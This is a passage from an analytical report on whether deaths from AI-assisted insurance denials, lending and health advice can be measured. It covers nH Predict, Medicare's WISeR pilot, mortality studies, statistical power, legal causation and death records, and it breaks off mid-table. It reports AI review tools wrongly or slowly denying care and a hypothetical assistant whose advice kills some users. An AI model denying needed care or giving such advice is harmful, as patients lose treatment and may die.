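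In November 2023, families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota over its use of a tool called nH Predict. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. His family says UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing-home care while he still needed it, and that they paid for it themselves until he died the following year. The families claim the tool has an error rate of about 90%. That figure comes from denials reversed on appeal, so it has the same selection problem as KFF's 80.7%. UnitedHealth says nH Predict is a guide to the help a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions.

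In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The case then moved into discovery, where the two sides exchange evidence. The ruling did not decide whether UnitedHealth had denied care improperly. Even if the families win, the public would learn little about deaths, because a contract claim requires them to show that UnitedHealth broke its promises to members, not that anyone died sooner.

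### WISeR, Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorization until January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The pilot runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington until the end of 2031, and one technology company reviews requests in each state. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* cites a KFF estimate that the pilot will affect 207,500 people in its first year.

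A doctor who wants to perform one of the listed procedures can ask for approval first, or perform it and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Companies may use AI to assess the request, but a licensed clinician must review every denial. A doctor can resubmit a denied request as often as necessary.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) explains how the companies earn money. CMS takes the average amount Medicare spends when it pays for the procedure in that area. It subtracts a discount for claims that Medicare would have refused anyway, pays the company 25% of the remainder, and multiplies that by a quality score:

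**payment per denial = average spending × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier**

Suppose the average is $4,000 and the discount is 10%. The company earns $900 for the denial if its quality score is good. The worst possible score lowers the multiplier only to 90%, so the company still earns $810. It gets nothing if the doctor resubmits within 120 days and wins approval, or if a later appeal succeeds.

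CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that these rules discourage bad denials. A company receives only one payment per patient for a given procedure, must cover the cost of every resubmission, and faces audits that can end its contract. CMS also says its coverage criteria have not changed. These safeguards work best when doctors contest denials. If the doctor gives up, the company keeps the $900 unless an audit catches the mistake. In traditional Medicare, people appealed only 6.4% of prior authorization denials in 2022, although resubmitting under WISeR is easier than appealing.

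The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the program. EFF found that one request had gone unanswered for 83 days, when the target was three. Two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, warned CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Some patients may therefore have had no real review for a time.

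*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, and Arizona's had sent no decision letters. Both companies told CMS that they had fixed the problems or most of their causes. In April, hospitals in Washington State said that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. Hanson points out that the letters do not show what happened to individual patients.

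Some doctors did describe individual patients in feedback that EFF released, including three who cried at the bedside while waiting for approval of a procedure for spinal fractures. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who had to make a second five-hour round trip for a spinal injection because he did not have approval the first time. These accounts involve pain and inconvenience rather than deaths because of the kinds of procedures on the list.

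The first-year list has 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators, knee surgery for arthritis and skin substitutes for slow-healing wounds. CMS excludes emergency services, services available only to inpatients, and any service that would put patients at substantial risk if delayed. Any effect on mortality in the first year is therefore likely to be small, and it could raise or lower deaths. A patient who waits for an injection may take more painkillers, while a patient who never gets an unnecessary implant avoids the risk of infection from surgery. Compared with other states, use of steroid injections fell by about 15% in the pilot states, and use of the other listed services fell by about 20% (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarizing a study by Neprash and Barnett). The researchers could not tell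 whether the missed procedures were the wasteful ones.

An earlier Medicare program shows that prior authorization can be close to harmless. CMS began requiring it for regular non-emergency ambulance rides in some states in 2014, and KFF reports savings of about $650 million over four years. Eliason and colleagues found in *Ambulance Taxis* that rides for dialysis patients dropped sharply but the patients' health did not get worse, which suggests that most of the lost rides were unnecessary.

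That reassurance may not hold if the list of services grows. A 2025 planning document that EFF obtained includes air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions in later years. CMS has been more cautious so far. In April 2026 it postponed review of deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

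The program's future is uncertain. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS should have submitted the plan to Congress before starting. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal, and a House committee's attempt to cut off the program's funding stalled. The temporary law that funds the program expires on December 11, 2026.

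Complete denial rates would help outsiders judge the program. Think Global Health asked the contractors about them, and the two that responded, in Oklahoma and Texas, referred the publication to CMS.

### What happened when drug coverage ran out early

No one has traced deaths to WISeR or nH Predict, but there is good evidence that coverage rules can cause deaths. *The Health Costs of Cost-Sharing* (Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer, 2024) found such evidence in an accidental feature of Medicare's drug benefit.

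For years the benefit had a gap in the middle. A plan paid most of a member's drug costs until total spending for the year reached a limit ($2,510 in 2008). After that the member paid much more, often the full price, until spending became very high.

Most people join when they turn 65, and the limit was $2,510 whichever month they joined. Someone who joined in February had to stretch it over eleven months, or about $228 a month, while someone who joined in September had to stretch it over four, or about $628 a month. The person who joined in September could take the same drugs without reaching the gap.

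People don't choose their birth month based on drug coverage, so those with small and large monthly budgets should otherwise be similar. This avoids most of the confounding in simple comparisons between people with good and bad insurance.

People with smaller budgets bought fewer drugs and died more often. For each $100 less in the monthly budget, monthly mortality rose by 0.0164 percentage points, or 13.9%, which implies an increase from about 0.118% to about 0.134%. That is about one extra death a month for every 6,100 people.

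Birth month could still affect death rates for other reasons. A person born in February, for example, is seven months older than one born in September of the same year, and older people die more often. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis 544 times on similar groups of people who did not face the same budget rule. The real estimate was larger than 97.8% of the resulting estimates, so only about a dozen were as large. This evidence is convincing but not beyond doubt, and the direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size.

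The pattern of cutbacks makes the result more believable. Patients gave up drugs that prevent deaths, including statins, which lower cholesterol, and some drugs that can be dangerous to stop suddenly. The patients most likely to have a heart attack cut back on statins more than low-risk patients did, contrary to a standard economic argument that patients who have to pay will drop the treatments that matter least to them. In a survey, only a third of 65-year-olds thought that a gap of up to a month in taking their drugs could have serious consequences.

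The gap in coverage was publicly known, and politicians complained for years about what it cost patients. Researchers needed an accident in the rules and a very large set of records to show that it also caused deaths. Medicare removed the gap in 2025.

### From drug budgets to denials

Prior authorization could be safer than a price rise that saves the same amount. When prices rise, patients decide which care to drop, and they often choose badly. A reviewer who applies sensible criteria could in principle refuse only useless treatment.

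*Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, by Brot and colleagues, measured how prior authorization affects drug use. Medicare assigns many low-income members to drug plans at random, and some plans require approval for a drug that others cover without it. The requirement cut use of the drug by 26.8%. About half of the deterred patients took a related drug instead, and the other half took none. The study did not find how many of the patients who took none needed a drug, the number that would matter most for deaths.

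Health insurers do seem to differ in how many of their members die. *Mortality Effects and Choice Across Private Health Insurance Plans* (Abaluck et al., 2021) examined Medicare Advantage plans that closed and forced their members to move. Members' death rates fell after a high-mortality plan closed and rose after a low-mortality plan closed. Plans that spent more on care tended to have lower mortality. Medicare's published quality ratings did not predict which plans were safer, so members could not use them to avoid the worse plans. The study doesn't show which plan practices caused the differences in mortality, so they can't be attributed to denials, let alone to software.

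Having insurance at all matters too. *Medicaid and Mortality* (Miller, Johnson and Wherry, 2021) found that annual mortality among low-income adults near retirement age fell by 0.132 percentage points, or 9.4%, in states that expanded Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. An experiment in which the tax authority sent letters also found that insurance lowered mortality in middle age. A study of a lottery for Medicaid places in Oregon found no clear change in deaths, but it was much smaller.

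### Does credit affect mortality?

Poor people die younger and people in debt are sicker, but illness also causes debt, so the correlation alone proves little. In one American study, cancer patients who filed for bankruptcy had a 79% higher death rate than similar patients who did not. Money trouble may explain some of that difference, but some surely arose because the sickest patients had the biggest bills and lost the most income.

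Dobbie and Song (2015), in *Debt Relief and Debtor Outcomes*, avoided this problem by comparing people whose bankruptcy cases went to lenient judges with people whose cases went to strict ones. Under Chapter 13 of American bankruptcy law, a court stops creditors from collecting while the debtor repays part of the debt over several years. Courts assign these cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges dismiss many more cases than others. They linked about 500,000 filings to tax and Social Security records.

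Bankruptcy protection lowered the risk of dying within five years by 1.2 percentage points, raised yearly earnings by $5,562 and cut foreclosures. Most of the difference came from debtors doing worse after their cases were dismissed, rather than from protected debtors recovering. The results apply to people whose cases a lenient judge would accept and a strict one would reject, a group already in serious trouble.

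The strongest evidence on the other side is *The Effects of Medical Debt Relief*, a randomized experiment that Kluender and colleagues ran with a charity that buys unpaid medical bills cheaply and cancels them. Between 2018 and 2020 the charity erased $169 million owed by 83,401 people, or about $2,000 each. On average the relief did not improve people's access to credit, financial distress or mental health, and some groups reported worse mental health. The researchers followed credit reports, collection accounts and survey answers, so the study has no result on deaths.

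The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Many of the medical debts were old bills that the debtors were no longer paying, so canceling them may have changed little in daily life, whereas bankruptcy protection can save a house and stop a creditor from taking part of a person's wages. Both results fit the idea that debt endangers health mainly when someone is about to lose a home or a job because of it. But *Wealth, Health, and Child Development* (Cesarini et al., 2016), a study of Swedish lottery players, found that large winnings did not lower mortality, and it ruled out an effect even one-sixth as large as the mortality gap between richer and poorer people would suggest. However, Sweden provides health care to everyone, and lottery players are not usually facing foreclosure.

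The closest test of the effects of refusing a loan took place in South Africa, where a lender agreed to approve, at random, some applicants it would narrowly have rejected. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2010) found that within a year or so these applicants were more likely to have kept their jobs and less likely to have gone hungry than those still rejected, even though the loans were very expensive. They also reported more stress. The study was far too small and short to measure any effect on deaths.

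### What AI changes in lending

Credit decisions were statistical long before the current wave of AI. FICO, the best-known American credit score, dates from 1989. A traditional scorecard estimates the chance of default by adding up points for a small number of facts, such as missed payments and the share of available credit in use. Machine-learning models estimate the same thing, but they can use many more variables and find combinations that no scorecard includes.

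The gain from machine learning can be modest. Fuster and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, found that it predicted default on American mortgages somewhat better than traditional models, but that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the change. Upstart, an online lender, reported more favorable results for its own model. In results published by the US consumer finance regulator in 2019, the model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, at interest rates 16% lower on average.

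A new lending model can affect mortality only through the applicants it treats differently from the old one. These applicants are mostly near the approval cutoff, and some gain a loan while others lose one. If lending affects health at all, AI lending would therefore help some households and harm others, with a net effect much smaller than the effect of credit itself. Even a household that gains a loan may not be better off, because a loan on bad terms can do damage.

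### Has anyone counted the deaths?

No published study appears to have measured how many people die or survive because of AI-assisted insurance or lending decisions. The studies above provide separate evidence that prior authorization reduces the use of treatment and that losing access to drugs or bankruptcy protection can kill. They cover different people and different decisions, and most did not involve AI, so multiplying their results together would not produce a credible death toll.

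The available evidence allows almost any answer. Suppose AI caused one in ten of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, and each of those denials raised the patient's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points. That would be 410 deaths. If the denials were mostly for treatments as useless as the dialysis patients' ambulance rides, the number could be zero, and if they spared people risky procedures, they could have prevented deaths overall. Both the one-in-ten share and the 0.1-point increase are invented, because insurers publish neither figure.

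Insurers know which requests their software flagged and what the reviewer then decided, and Medicare knows when its members die. To tell whether the software changed who died, researchers would also need to know what the reviewer would have decided without it, and ordinary records do not contain that.

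## How small a rise in deaths can statistics detect?

Researchers who can't see individual decisions can still count deaths, because the United States registers nearly all of them and death is one of the least ambiguous outcomes in medicine. But if the hypothetical health assistant caused 500 excess deaths in a year, they would be hard to detect among about 3 million total deaths.

### Noise in the national count

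Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, put American deaths in 2025 at 3,094,593. This total would vary from year to year even if nothing else changed, because whether someone dies in a given year is partly luck. If deaths occur independently of each other, the standard deviation of the count (how far it typically strays from its average) is roughly its square root, here about 1,760. Chance alone would move the total more than 3,400 from its average in about one year in 20. The assistant's 500 deaths are less than a third of one standard deviation.

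Detecting a rise by comparing one year with the next is harder still, because both counts vary. Even in a country where nothing else changed, deaths would have to rise by about 7,000 for an 80% chance of detecting the increase this way.

The number of deaths changes from year to year for many reasons besides chance. Deaths fell by 18,298 in 2024, according to the National Center for Health Statistics (2026), and then rose by about 22,000 in 2025. Deaths from flu and pneumonia alone rose from 48,139 to 56,511, an increase almost 17 times as large as the assistant's toll. A hot summer can also add deaths, and a new virus can add far more.

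The population is also getting older. In 2025 the age-adjusted death rate was the lowest on record and 4.6% below 2024's, yet more people died. The death rate fell among people aged 75 to 84, but there were more people of that age, so the number of deaths among them rose by about 31,000.

Analysts can adjust for age, but this requires population estimates, and the Census Bureau changed its method for making them between those two years. Among people of more than one race, deaths rose slightly, from 16,782 to 17,082, while the calculated death rate fell by 44%. Ahmad and colleagues warn that the new estimates may greatly affect this group's figures, and the change surely explains most of that fall. To find 500 excess deaths in the national total, an analyst would have to predict the number of deaths without the assistant to within 0.02%, and nobody can forecast a flu season that accurately.

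How easily a rise in deaths can be detected depends on the age of the people who die. In 2025, 5,658 children aged 5 to 14 died, 282 fewer than the year before. An extra 500 deaths in this group would be a rise of about 9%, and officials would almost certainly investigate. Among people aged 85 and older, who had 900,375 deaths, an extra 500 would be a rise of 0.06%. Bad medical advice is most dangerous to people who are old or ill, so most of its victims would probably be in the age groups where extra deaths are hardest to detect.

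### How many people a study needs

A better method is to compare people who had the exposure with people who did not over the same period, so that flu and heat affect both groups. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

**n ≈ 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²**

Here n is the number of people in each group, p is the baseline risk of death, and d is the difference in risk the researchers want to detect, written as a proportion (0.1 percentage points is 0.001). The term p(1 − p) is the variance of an outcome that either happens or doesn't, and it is close to p when death is rare.

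The 15.7 comes from the usual standards for statistical significance and power. Researchers normally call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. This requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate would fall short half the time. Adding another 0.84 raises the chance of a significant result to 80%, the usual target for power. The true difference must therefore be 2.8 standard errors from zero. *Simulated Power Analyses for Observational Studies* (Black, Hollingsworth and colleagues, 2022) gives the same rule. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is √(2p(1 − p)/n). Setting d equal to 2.8 times that and solving for n gives the formula, with 2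 × 2.8² ≈ 15.7.

With a baseline risk of 1%, the formula gives these results:

| Rise in the risk of death | Risk with exposure | People needed per group | Expected deaths in the unexposed group | Extra deaths in the exposed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10% | 155,000 | 1,550 | 155 |
| 5% | 1.05% | 620,000 | 6,200 | 310 |
| 1% | 1.01% | 15.5 million | 155,000 | 1,550 |

Because the formula squares d, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, and detecting one a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many.

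The smallest rise in deaths a study can detect depends mainly on how many deaths it records. To detect a relative rise of r, the unexposed group must have about 15.7/r² deaths, whatever the baseline risk. A 10% rise (r = 0.1) requires about 1,570 deaths, which could come from 155,000 ordinary adults or from 16,000 patients with a baseline risk of 10%. The randomized trial in the Nairobi clinics had six deaths among 9,347 patients. At roughly that death rate, a trial would need about 2.4 million patients in each group to detect a 10% change in mortality. Detecting a 26% fall in unexpected deaths, the figure from the Toronto hospital, would require only about 11,000 patients per group on a ward where two in 100 die unexpectedly.

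These numbers are minimums, because the formula assumes that patients' outcomes are independent, but patients in the same hospital share staff, equipment and outbreaks. If whole hospitals adopt a tool and researchers study 1,000 patients in each, a correlation of just 0.001 between the outcomes of patients in the same hospital doubles the number of people needed.

### Dilution

The hypothetical assistant adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk of death for only 1% of its users, so the average rise across all users is 0.005 percentage points. To detect that rise over a baseline of 0.9% by comparing users with non-users, researchers would need about 56 million people in each group by the formula, but the assistant has only 10 million users. Even if they compared all 10 million with everyone else in the country, they could reliably detect only an excess of about 850 deaths or more.

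Now suppose researchers could find the people whose decisions changed. These people are probably sicker than average, so assume the assistant raises their risk of death from 2% to 2.5%. The formula gives about 12,000 people per group. This is slightly too low, because a rise this large makes deaths more variable in the riskier group, and a more exact version gives about 14,000. The 100,000 affected users are more than enough.

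Without dilution, the effect is 100 times as large, and because the formula squares the effect, the required number falls by a factor of 10,000. The higher baseline partly offsets this, leaving a reduction by a factor of about 4,000. No country could match this by counting more deaths, so knowing which decisions AI changed helps detection far more than a larger mortality database would.

Researchers could still detect the harm without knowing which users had acted on the advice. Suppose chat logs show that 500,000 users asked about stopping a medicine, and that this group includes all 100,000 whose decisions changed. The average added risk in the group is 0.1 percentage points. At a 2% baseline risk, a study would need about 310,000 people per group to detect that increase.

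Dilution is worse when a tool helps some people and harms others. In the mixed version of the example, the tool prevents 300 deaths and causes 200. Detecting the net effect by comparing users with non-users would take about 1.4 billion people in each group, roughly four times the population of the United States. Even if such a study were possible, it would show a tiny net benefit and would not reveal the 200 deaths.

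Studying more people does not remove confounding. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter of a manual for American judges, illustrate the problem using an invented study in which drinkers get emphysema twice as often as non-drinkers. The link disappears when smokers and nonsmokers are examined separately, because drinkers in the study are more likely to smoke. People who use an AI health assistant also differ from people who don't, perhaps in age, income or how much they worry about their health. If users' baseline risk of death were 1% lower than non-users', about 900 fewer of them would die each year for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Researchers who ignored this difference would conclude that the assistant had prevented about 400 deaths when it had caused 500.

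Some epidemiologists distrust small effects for this reason. Green and colleagues quote a standard text on cancer statistics, according to which relative risks below 2 "may readily reflect some unperceived bias or confounding factor". The assistant's relative risk across all users is 1.006. Random assignment would remove the bias, but a comparison across all users would still need 56 million people per group.

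### What state and county data can show

Black and colleagues tested how large a change in deaths has to be before standard methods can detect it in real American data. Their example was the expansion of Medicaid, which many states, but not all, adopted from 2014. Miller, Johnson and Wherry had used linked individual records to show that the expansion reduced deaths. Black's team wanted to know whether researchers could detect such an effect using only ordinary death statistics for states and counties.

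They studied people aged 55 to 64 in 22 states that expanded Medicaid and 19 that did not, and focused on deaths that timely medical care might have prevented. The usual method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in death rates in one group of states with the change in the other. A stricter version, the triple difference, also subtracts the change among people aged 65 to 74 in the same places. These people already had Medicare, so the expansion should not have affected them.

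To measure the power of these methods, the researchers created data with a known effect. They took real deaths from 2001 to 2013, before the main expansion, picked 22 of the 41 states at random, and pretended that those states had expanded Medicaid in 2011. They then deleted deaths at random in those states to imitate a policy that saved lives. For a 0.5% reduction, each relevant death had a 0.005 chance of deletion. They ran the standard analysis and recorded whether it found a significant effect. They repeated this 1,000 times, with imposed effects from zero to 8%.

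The smallest reduction that the analysis could detect 80% of the time was 2.17% with the triple difference on state data and 2.33% on county data. With the simpler method, the figures were 2.55% and 2.88%. Other reasonable choices changed the threshold, but it was just above 2% in most versions. Two percent of all deaths at ages 55 to 64 in 2025 would be about 7,000.

Using state data on the real expansion, the researchers estimated a 1.53% fall in preventable deaths. In their simulations, a true effect of that size produced a significant result only 51% of the time. They found no clear effect in the county data. The simulations modeled lives saved, but the arithmetic is essentially the same for lives lost. If an AI tool raised preventable deaths in this age group by 1% across half the country, these methods would more likely than not miss it.

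Much of the problem is that the expansion gave insurance to only about 2% of people aged 55 to 64, which dilutes any effect on the death rate of the whole age group. If the newly insured had the same death rate as everyone else their age, deaths among them would have to fall by 109% to produce a 2.17% fall across the group, which is impossible. A 30% fall among the newly insured, still a very large effect for insurance, would be enough only if they were 3.8 times as likely to die as other people their age.

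Focusing on groups that gained more insurance made effects on deaths harder to detect. With the triple difference on state data, the minimum detectable effect averaged about 6% across subgroups defined by sex, race, education or cause of death. Death rates fluctuate more in smaller groups, and this outweighed the benefit of a stronger effect.

Narrowing by education helps less than the earlier arithmetic might suggest because education is a crude guide to who gained insurance. About 4.5% of people who had not finished high school gained it, 2.25 times the overall share. The average effect in that group is therefore 2.25 times as large, and a study needs about a fifth as many people to detect it. So narrowing helps only if the subgroup contains more than a fifth of the original population. If analysts knew exactly who was affected, the share would be 100%, and even a tiny subgroup would be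 worth studying. An analyst who looked for AI deaths among, say, college graduates under 50, because they use chatbots more, would probably lose more from the smaller sample than they gained from the larger average effect.

Black and colleagues also simulated richer data that linked deaths to income and earlier insurance. If 10% of a group in the linked data gained coverage, their method could reliably detect a 2.4% fall in deaths within that group. They say the strongest evidence that insurance saves lives, including an experiment with letters from the tax authority, relied on large sets of individual records.

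Even a very large sample may not be enough to detect a small effect. Black's team describes work by the economists Lewis and Rao on 25 large online advertising campaigns. Most of the campaigns had too little statistical power to show whether they paid for themselves, even with millions of observations, because purchases vary so much from person to person that the small effect of an ad is hard to detect. If companies with a strong financial motive and excellent data struggle to measure how their ads affect sales, an effect on deaths will be no easier to find with the same methods.

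Studies of even very large interventions can be inconclusive. When Medicare began in 1965, insurance coverage among older Americans rose by about 75%. Finkelstein and McKnight, whose study Black and colleagues summarize, found no discernible effect on deaths, but their 95% confidence interval after five years ran from a 3.9% fall to a 3.6% rise. A study with that interval could not rule out a 3% rise, which among people 65 and older today would be about 72,000 more deaths a year.

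### Why weak studies exaggerate

A study with too little power usually finds nothing, and readers may wrongly take that as reassurance. When such a study does find something, it nearly always overstates the effect.

Suppose researchers compare one million users of the assistant with one million similar non-users. About 9,000 people in each group would die anyway, and the assistant adds 50 deaths. The standard error of the difference is about 134 deaths, so the result is significant only if the observed difference is at least 262, more than five times the true difference. About one such study in 15 would get a significant result by chance, and about one in seven of those results would wrongly suggest that the assistant saves lives.

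Black and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations. When they imposed effects smaller than 1%, the significant estimates were on average two to five times too large, and for the smallest effects almost 10% had the wrong sign. Both problems shrank as the effect grew, and wrong signs became negligible above 1%. Weak studies are common, as the researchers cite an estimate that median power in economics is below 18%.

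A large, significant estimate does not show that a study had enough power. The 2.8 rule applies to the true effect, and an estimate can exceed 2.8 standard errors by chance even when the true effect is smaller. Researchers have to use outside evidence to choose a plausible effect size and calculate beforehand whether the study could detect it.

Journals and reporters prefer striking results, so the first widely reported study of AI deaths could easily overstate their number several times over. A larger study would then find far fewer, or no significant increase, and people would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the harm had been imaginary. Early claims that AI saves lives could be exaggerated in the same way, and companies have more reason to publicize them.

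### Why nobody can say which death it was

Suppose researchers overcame all this and established that an AI system raised the risk of death with a relative risk of 1.05. For every 100 deaths that would have happened anyway, 105 now occur. Five are excess deaths, but the other 100 look just like them. The chance that any one of the 105 was caused by the system is 5/105, or about 5%. The general formula is

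**probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR**

where RR is the relative risk. At a relative risk of 2, the probability is 50%.

This problem doesn't arise for a few diseases that have only one cause. Asbestosis, for instance, occurs only after exposure to asbestos, so a diagnosis identifies the cause.

In the hypothetical example, about 90,500 of the assistant's 10 million users die in the year, 500 of them because of it. For a randomly chosen user who died, the probability that the assistant was responsible is about 0.6%. If his family can show that he changed a decision because of the assistant, then his risk of death rose from 2% to 2.5%, a relative risk of 1.25, and the probability is 20%. If they can also show that he stopped a blood thinner and then died of a stroke, the probability depends on the relative risk of stroke after stopping that drug, which could be much higher than 1.25.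 Detailed records help in individual cases for the same reason they help in large studies.

Green and colleagues list several assumptions behind the formula that matter here. One is that the exposure multiplies everyone's risk by the same amount. An average relative risk of 1.5 could instead mean a five-fold risk for 10% of people and a 1.1-fold risk for everyone else, in which case the probability of causation would be 80% for someone in the first group and 9% for someone in the second. The formula also assumes that the exposure protects nobody. The mixed version of the assistant has a relative risk slightly below 1, so the formula would attribute no deaths to it, although it caused 200. Finally, if an exposure brings forward illness that would have come later anyway, the formula understates the chance that it did so in a given case. This is a serious limitation when the outcome is death,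 because everyone dies eventually.

The 50% mark matters because a plaintiff in an American civil case must show that a claim is more likely true than not. Some courts have therefore looked for a relative risk above 2. *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a list of decisions compiled by Schachtman Law, a defense lawyer's site, includes a 1995 federal appeals ruling on Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy. The judges said a population study could prove causation only if it showed that mothers who took the drug were more than twice as likely to have children with the limb defects at issue.

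Texas has been especially strict. Leonel Garza was 71 and had lived with heart disease for two decades when he started taking the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib), and a heart attack killed him within a month. His family sued the manufacturer, but in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Felicia Garza, et al*, Hecht (2011) held for the Texas Supreme Court that their evidence was legally insufficient to prove causation. Under the ruling, plaintiffs who rely on population studies must produce two independent studies showing a doubled risk in people who used the product in much the same way as the injured person, according to vLex's *Texas Supreme Court Imposes Strict Standards Governing Use Of Epidemiological Evidence* (2011).

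Other courts do not require a doubled risk. Green and colleagues cite a New Jersey federal court that treated a relative risk of 2 as one factor among others, rather than a "password" that settles the matter, and a Kansas federal court that rejected the threshold but added that even a higher figure might not be enough. In 2002 the appeals court that had decided the Bendectin case recognized, this time under Washington State law, that individual factors can change the probability that an exposure caused a patient's disease. If genetics causes half the cases of a disease and tests rule it out for one patient, a relative risk above 1.5 may be enough for that patient. A doubled risk is therefore a common benchmark in American courts, but not a universal rule. The law firm Dechert reports that a fourth edition of the judges' manual came out on December 31, 2025, and Schachtman Law's *The 4th Reference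 Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* finds that its epidemiology chapter keeps much of the old text.

Other causes are harder to rule out for deaths from AI advice than for cases of a rare cancer, because most of the deaths would come from common illnesses with many causes. Garza's long history of heart disease is typical of the people most at risk.

A strict threshold also produces odd results. A system that raised the risk of death by 5% for a million people with a baseline risk of 1% would cause 500 deaths, but none of the 10,500 bereaved families could show that it was probably responsible. A device that slightly more than doubled the same risk for 1,000 people would cause about 10 deaths, and all of the roughly 20 bereaved families could win. Some legal scholars and judges, notably Richard Posner, have proposed awarding damages in proportion to the probability of causation.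 Each of the 10,500 families would then receive about 5% of full compensation. According to Green and colleagues, no court had adopted such a rule for toxic substances as of 2011.

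## Would existing reporting systems record these deaths?

Nobody can study a death as an AI death, or sue over it as one, until someone connects it with an AI system. Governments, researchers and hospitals already collect records of deaths and of AI failures that could in principle reveal the connection. But most records of AI failures begin with someone who has already noticed a link.

### Death certificates

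In the United States, a doctor, medical examiner or coroner completes a certificate for nearly every death. The certifier records the disease or injury that began the chain of events leading to the death, any contributing conditions, and whether the death was natural, an accident, a suicide or a homicide. The form has no field for an algorithm's role in a death, so if a man stops his blood thinner on a chatbot's advice and dies of a stroke, the certificate will correctly list only the stroke.

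Death certificates are also often wrong about medical causes, and COVID-19 deaths offer a way to measure the error. Boston University's *New Estimates of Uncounted COVID-19 Deaths Reveal Critical Gaps* describes a study that Mathew Kiang, Andrew Stokes and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in 2026. Hospitals tested nearly every patient for the virus, so the researchers trusted hospital death certificates. They trained a machine-learning model on those certificates, then applied it to people who died elsewhere, where testing was patchy. The data covered adults aged 25 and over who died of natural causes between March 2020 and December 2021.

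The model estimated that 995,787 people died of COVID-19, according to CIDRAP's *Early official COVID death tolls may have undercounted by 19%*, but only 840,251 death certificates mentioned the disease anywhere. The estimate is 19% above the official count, which means the count missed about one COVID-19 death in six. More than 111,000 of the missing deaths happened at home. Certifiers attributed many of the missing deaths to Alzheimer's disease, heart disease or diabetes.

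The researchers' uncertainty range, 990,313 to 1,001,363, seems too narrow for their method. Dinerstein points out in *Bring Out Your Dead* that hospital death certificates are an unreliable standard. In one comparison with autopsies, 30% of certificates completed by fairly experienced doctors omitted the condition that started the fatal sequence. The researchers also assume that COVID-19 deaths at home follow the same patterns as those in hospitals, which they consider the biggest potential source of bias. Still, the government's estimate of excess deaths for the same period, based on a quite different method, is also just under a million.

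The missing deaths were unevenly spread. The estimated toll exceeded the official one by 67% in Alabama, by 34% in the poorest fifth of counties and by 31% among Hispanic people, compared with 15% among white people. Many American counties leave death investigation to coroners, who need no medical background. It seems likely that people with little access to doctors rely more on chatbots, though this is a guess. If they do, death certificates would be least reliable where people rely on AI advice most.

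Certifiers missed a sixth of COVID-19 deaths even though the disease had a laboratory test, an official code and worldwide attention. A death caused by an AI-mediated decision would have none of these. More testing and better training could have corrected many of the COVID-19 certificates, but the stroke patient's certificate contains no mistake to correct. Deaths with a wrong or incomplete cause are still counted in the total, so researchers who know who was exposed can compare deaths from all causes.

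Adding a question about AI advice to the death certificate would not help much either. There is a precedent, since the standard US certificate includes a question about whether tobacco contributed to the death. But smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer more than tenfold, so the probability of causation for a smoker with lung cancer is over 90%, and a doctor can tick "yes" with confidence. For a randomly chosen user of the hypothetical health assistant who died, the probability that the assistant caused the death was about 0.6%. A careful certifier would answer "no" on all 90,500 certificates and would nearly always be right, but the official number of deaths from the assistant would be zero instead of 500.

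### Incident databases

The two main public collections of AI failures are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Both work from news reports, which don't cover harms like a thousand people giving up a blood-pressure drug too early. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that relying on news favors sudden, dramatic events covered in English and neglects chronic or diffuse harm.

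An incident count also depends on how much harm a system does per use, how many people use it and how likely anyone is to report the harm. Twice as many entries could mean worse systems, twice as many users or new press interest. Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these factors as an epidemiologist would. The analyst first writes a narrow question that specifies who is at risk, through what contact, of what event and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. If harm has grown more slowly than exposure, each use has become safer, even if total harm has risen.

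Their worked example concerns how often chatbots encourage thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage them, when Americans seek support for those thoughts. Because the databases could give only a minimum count, the researchers combined estimates of user numbers with figures from OpenAI. The company had reported that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published how often its models responded well.

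| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
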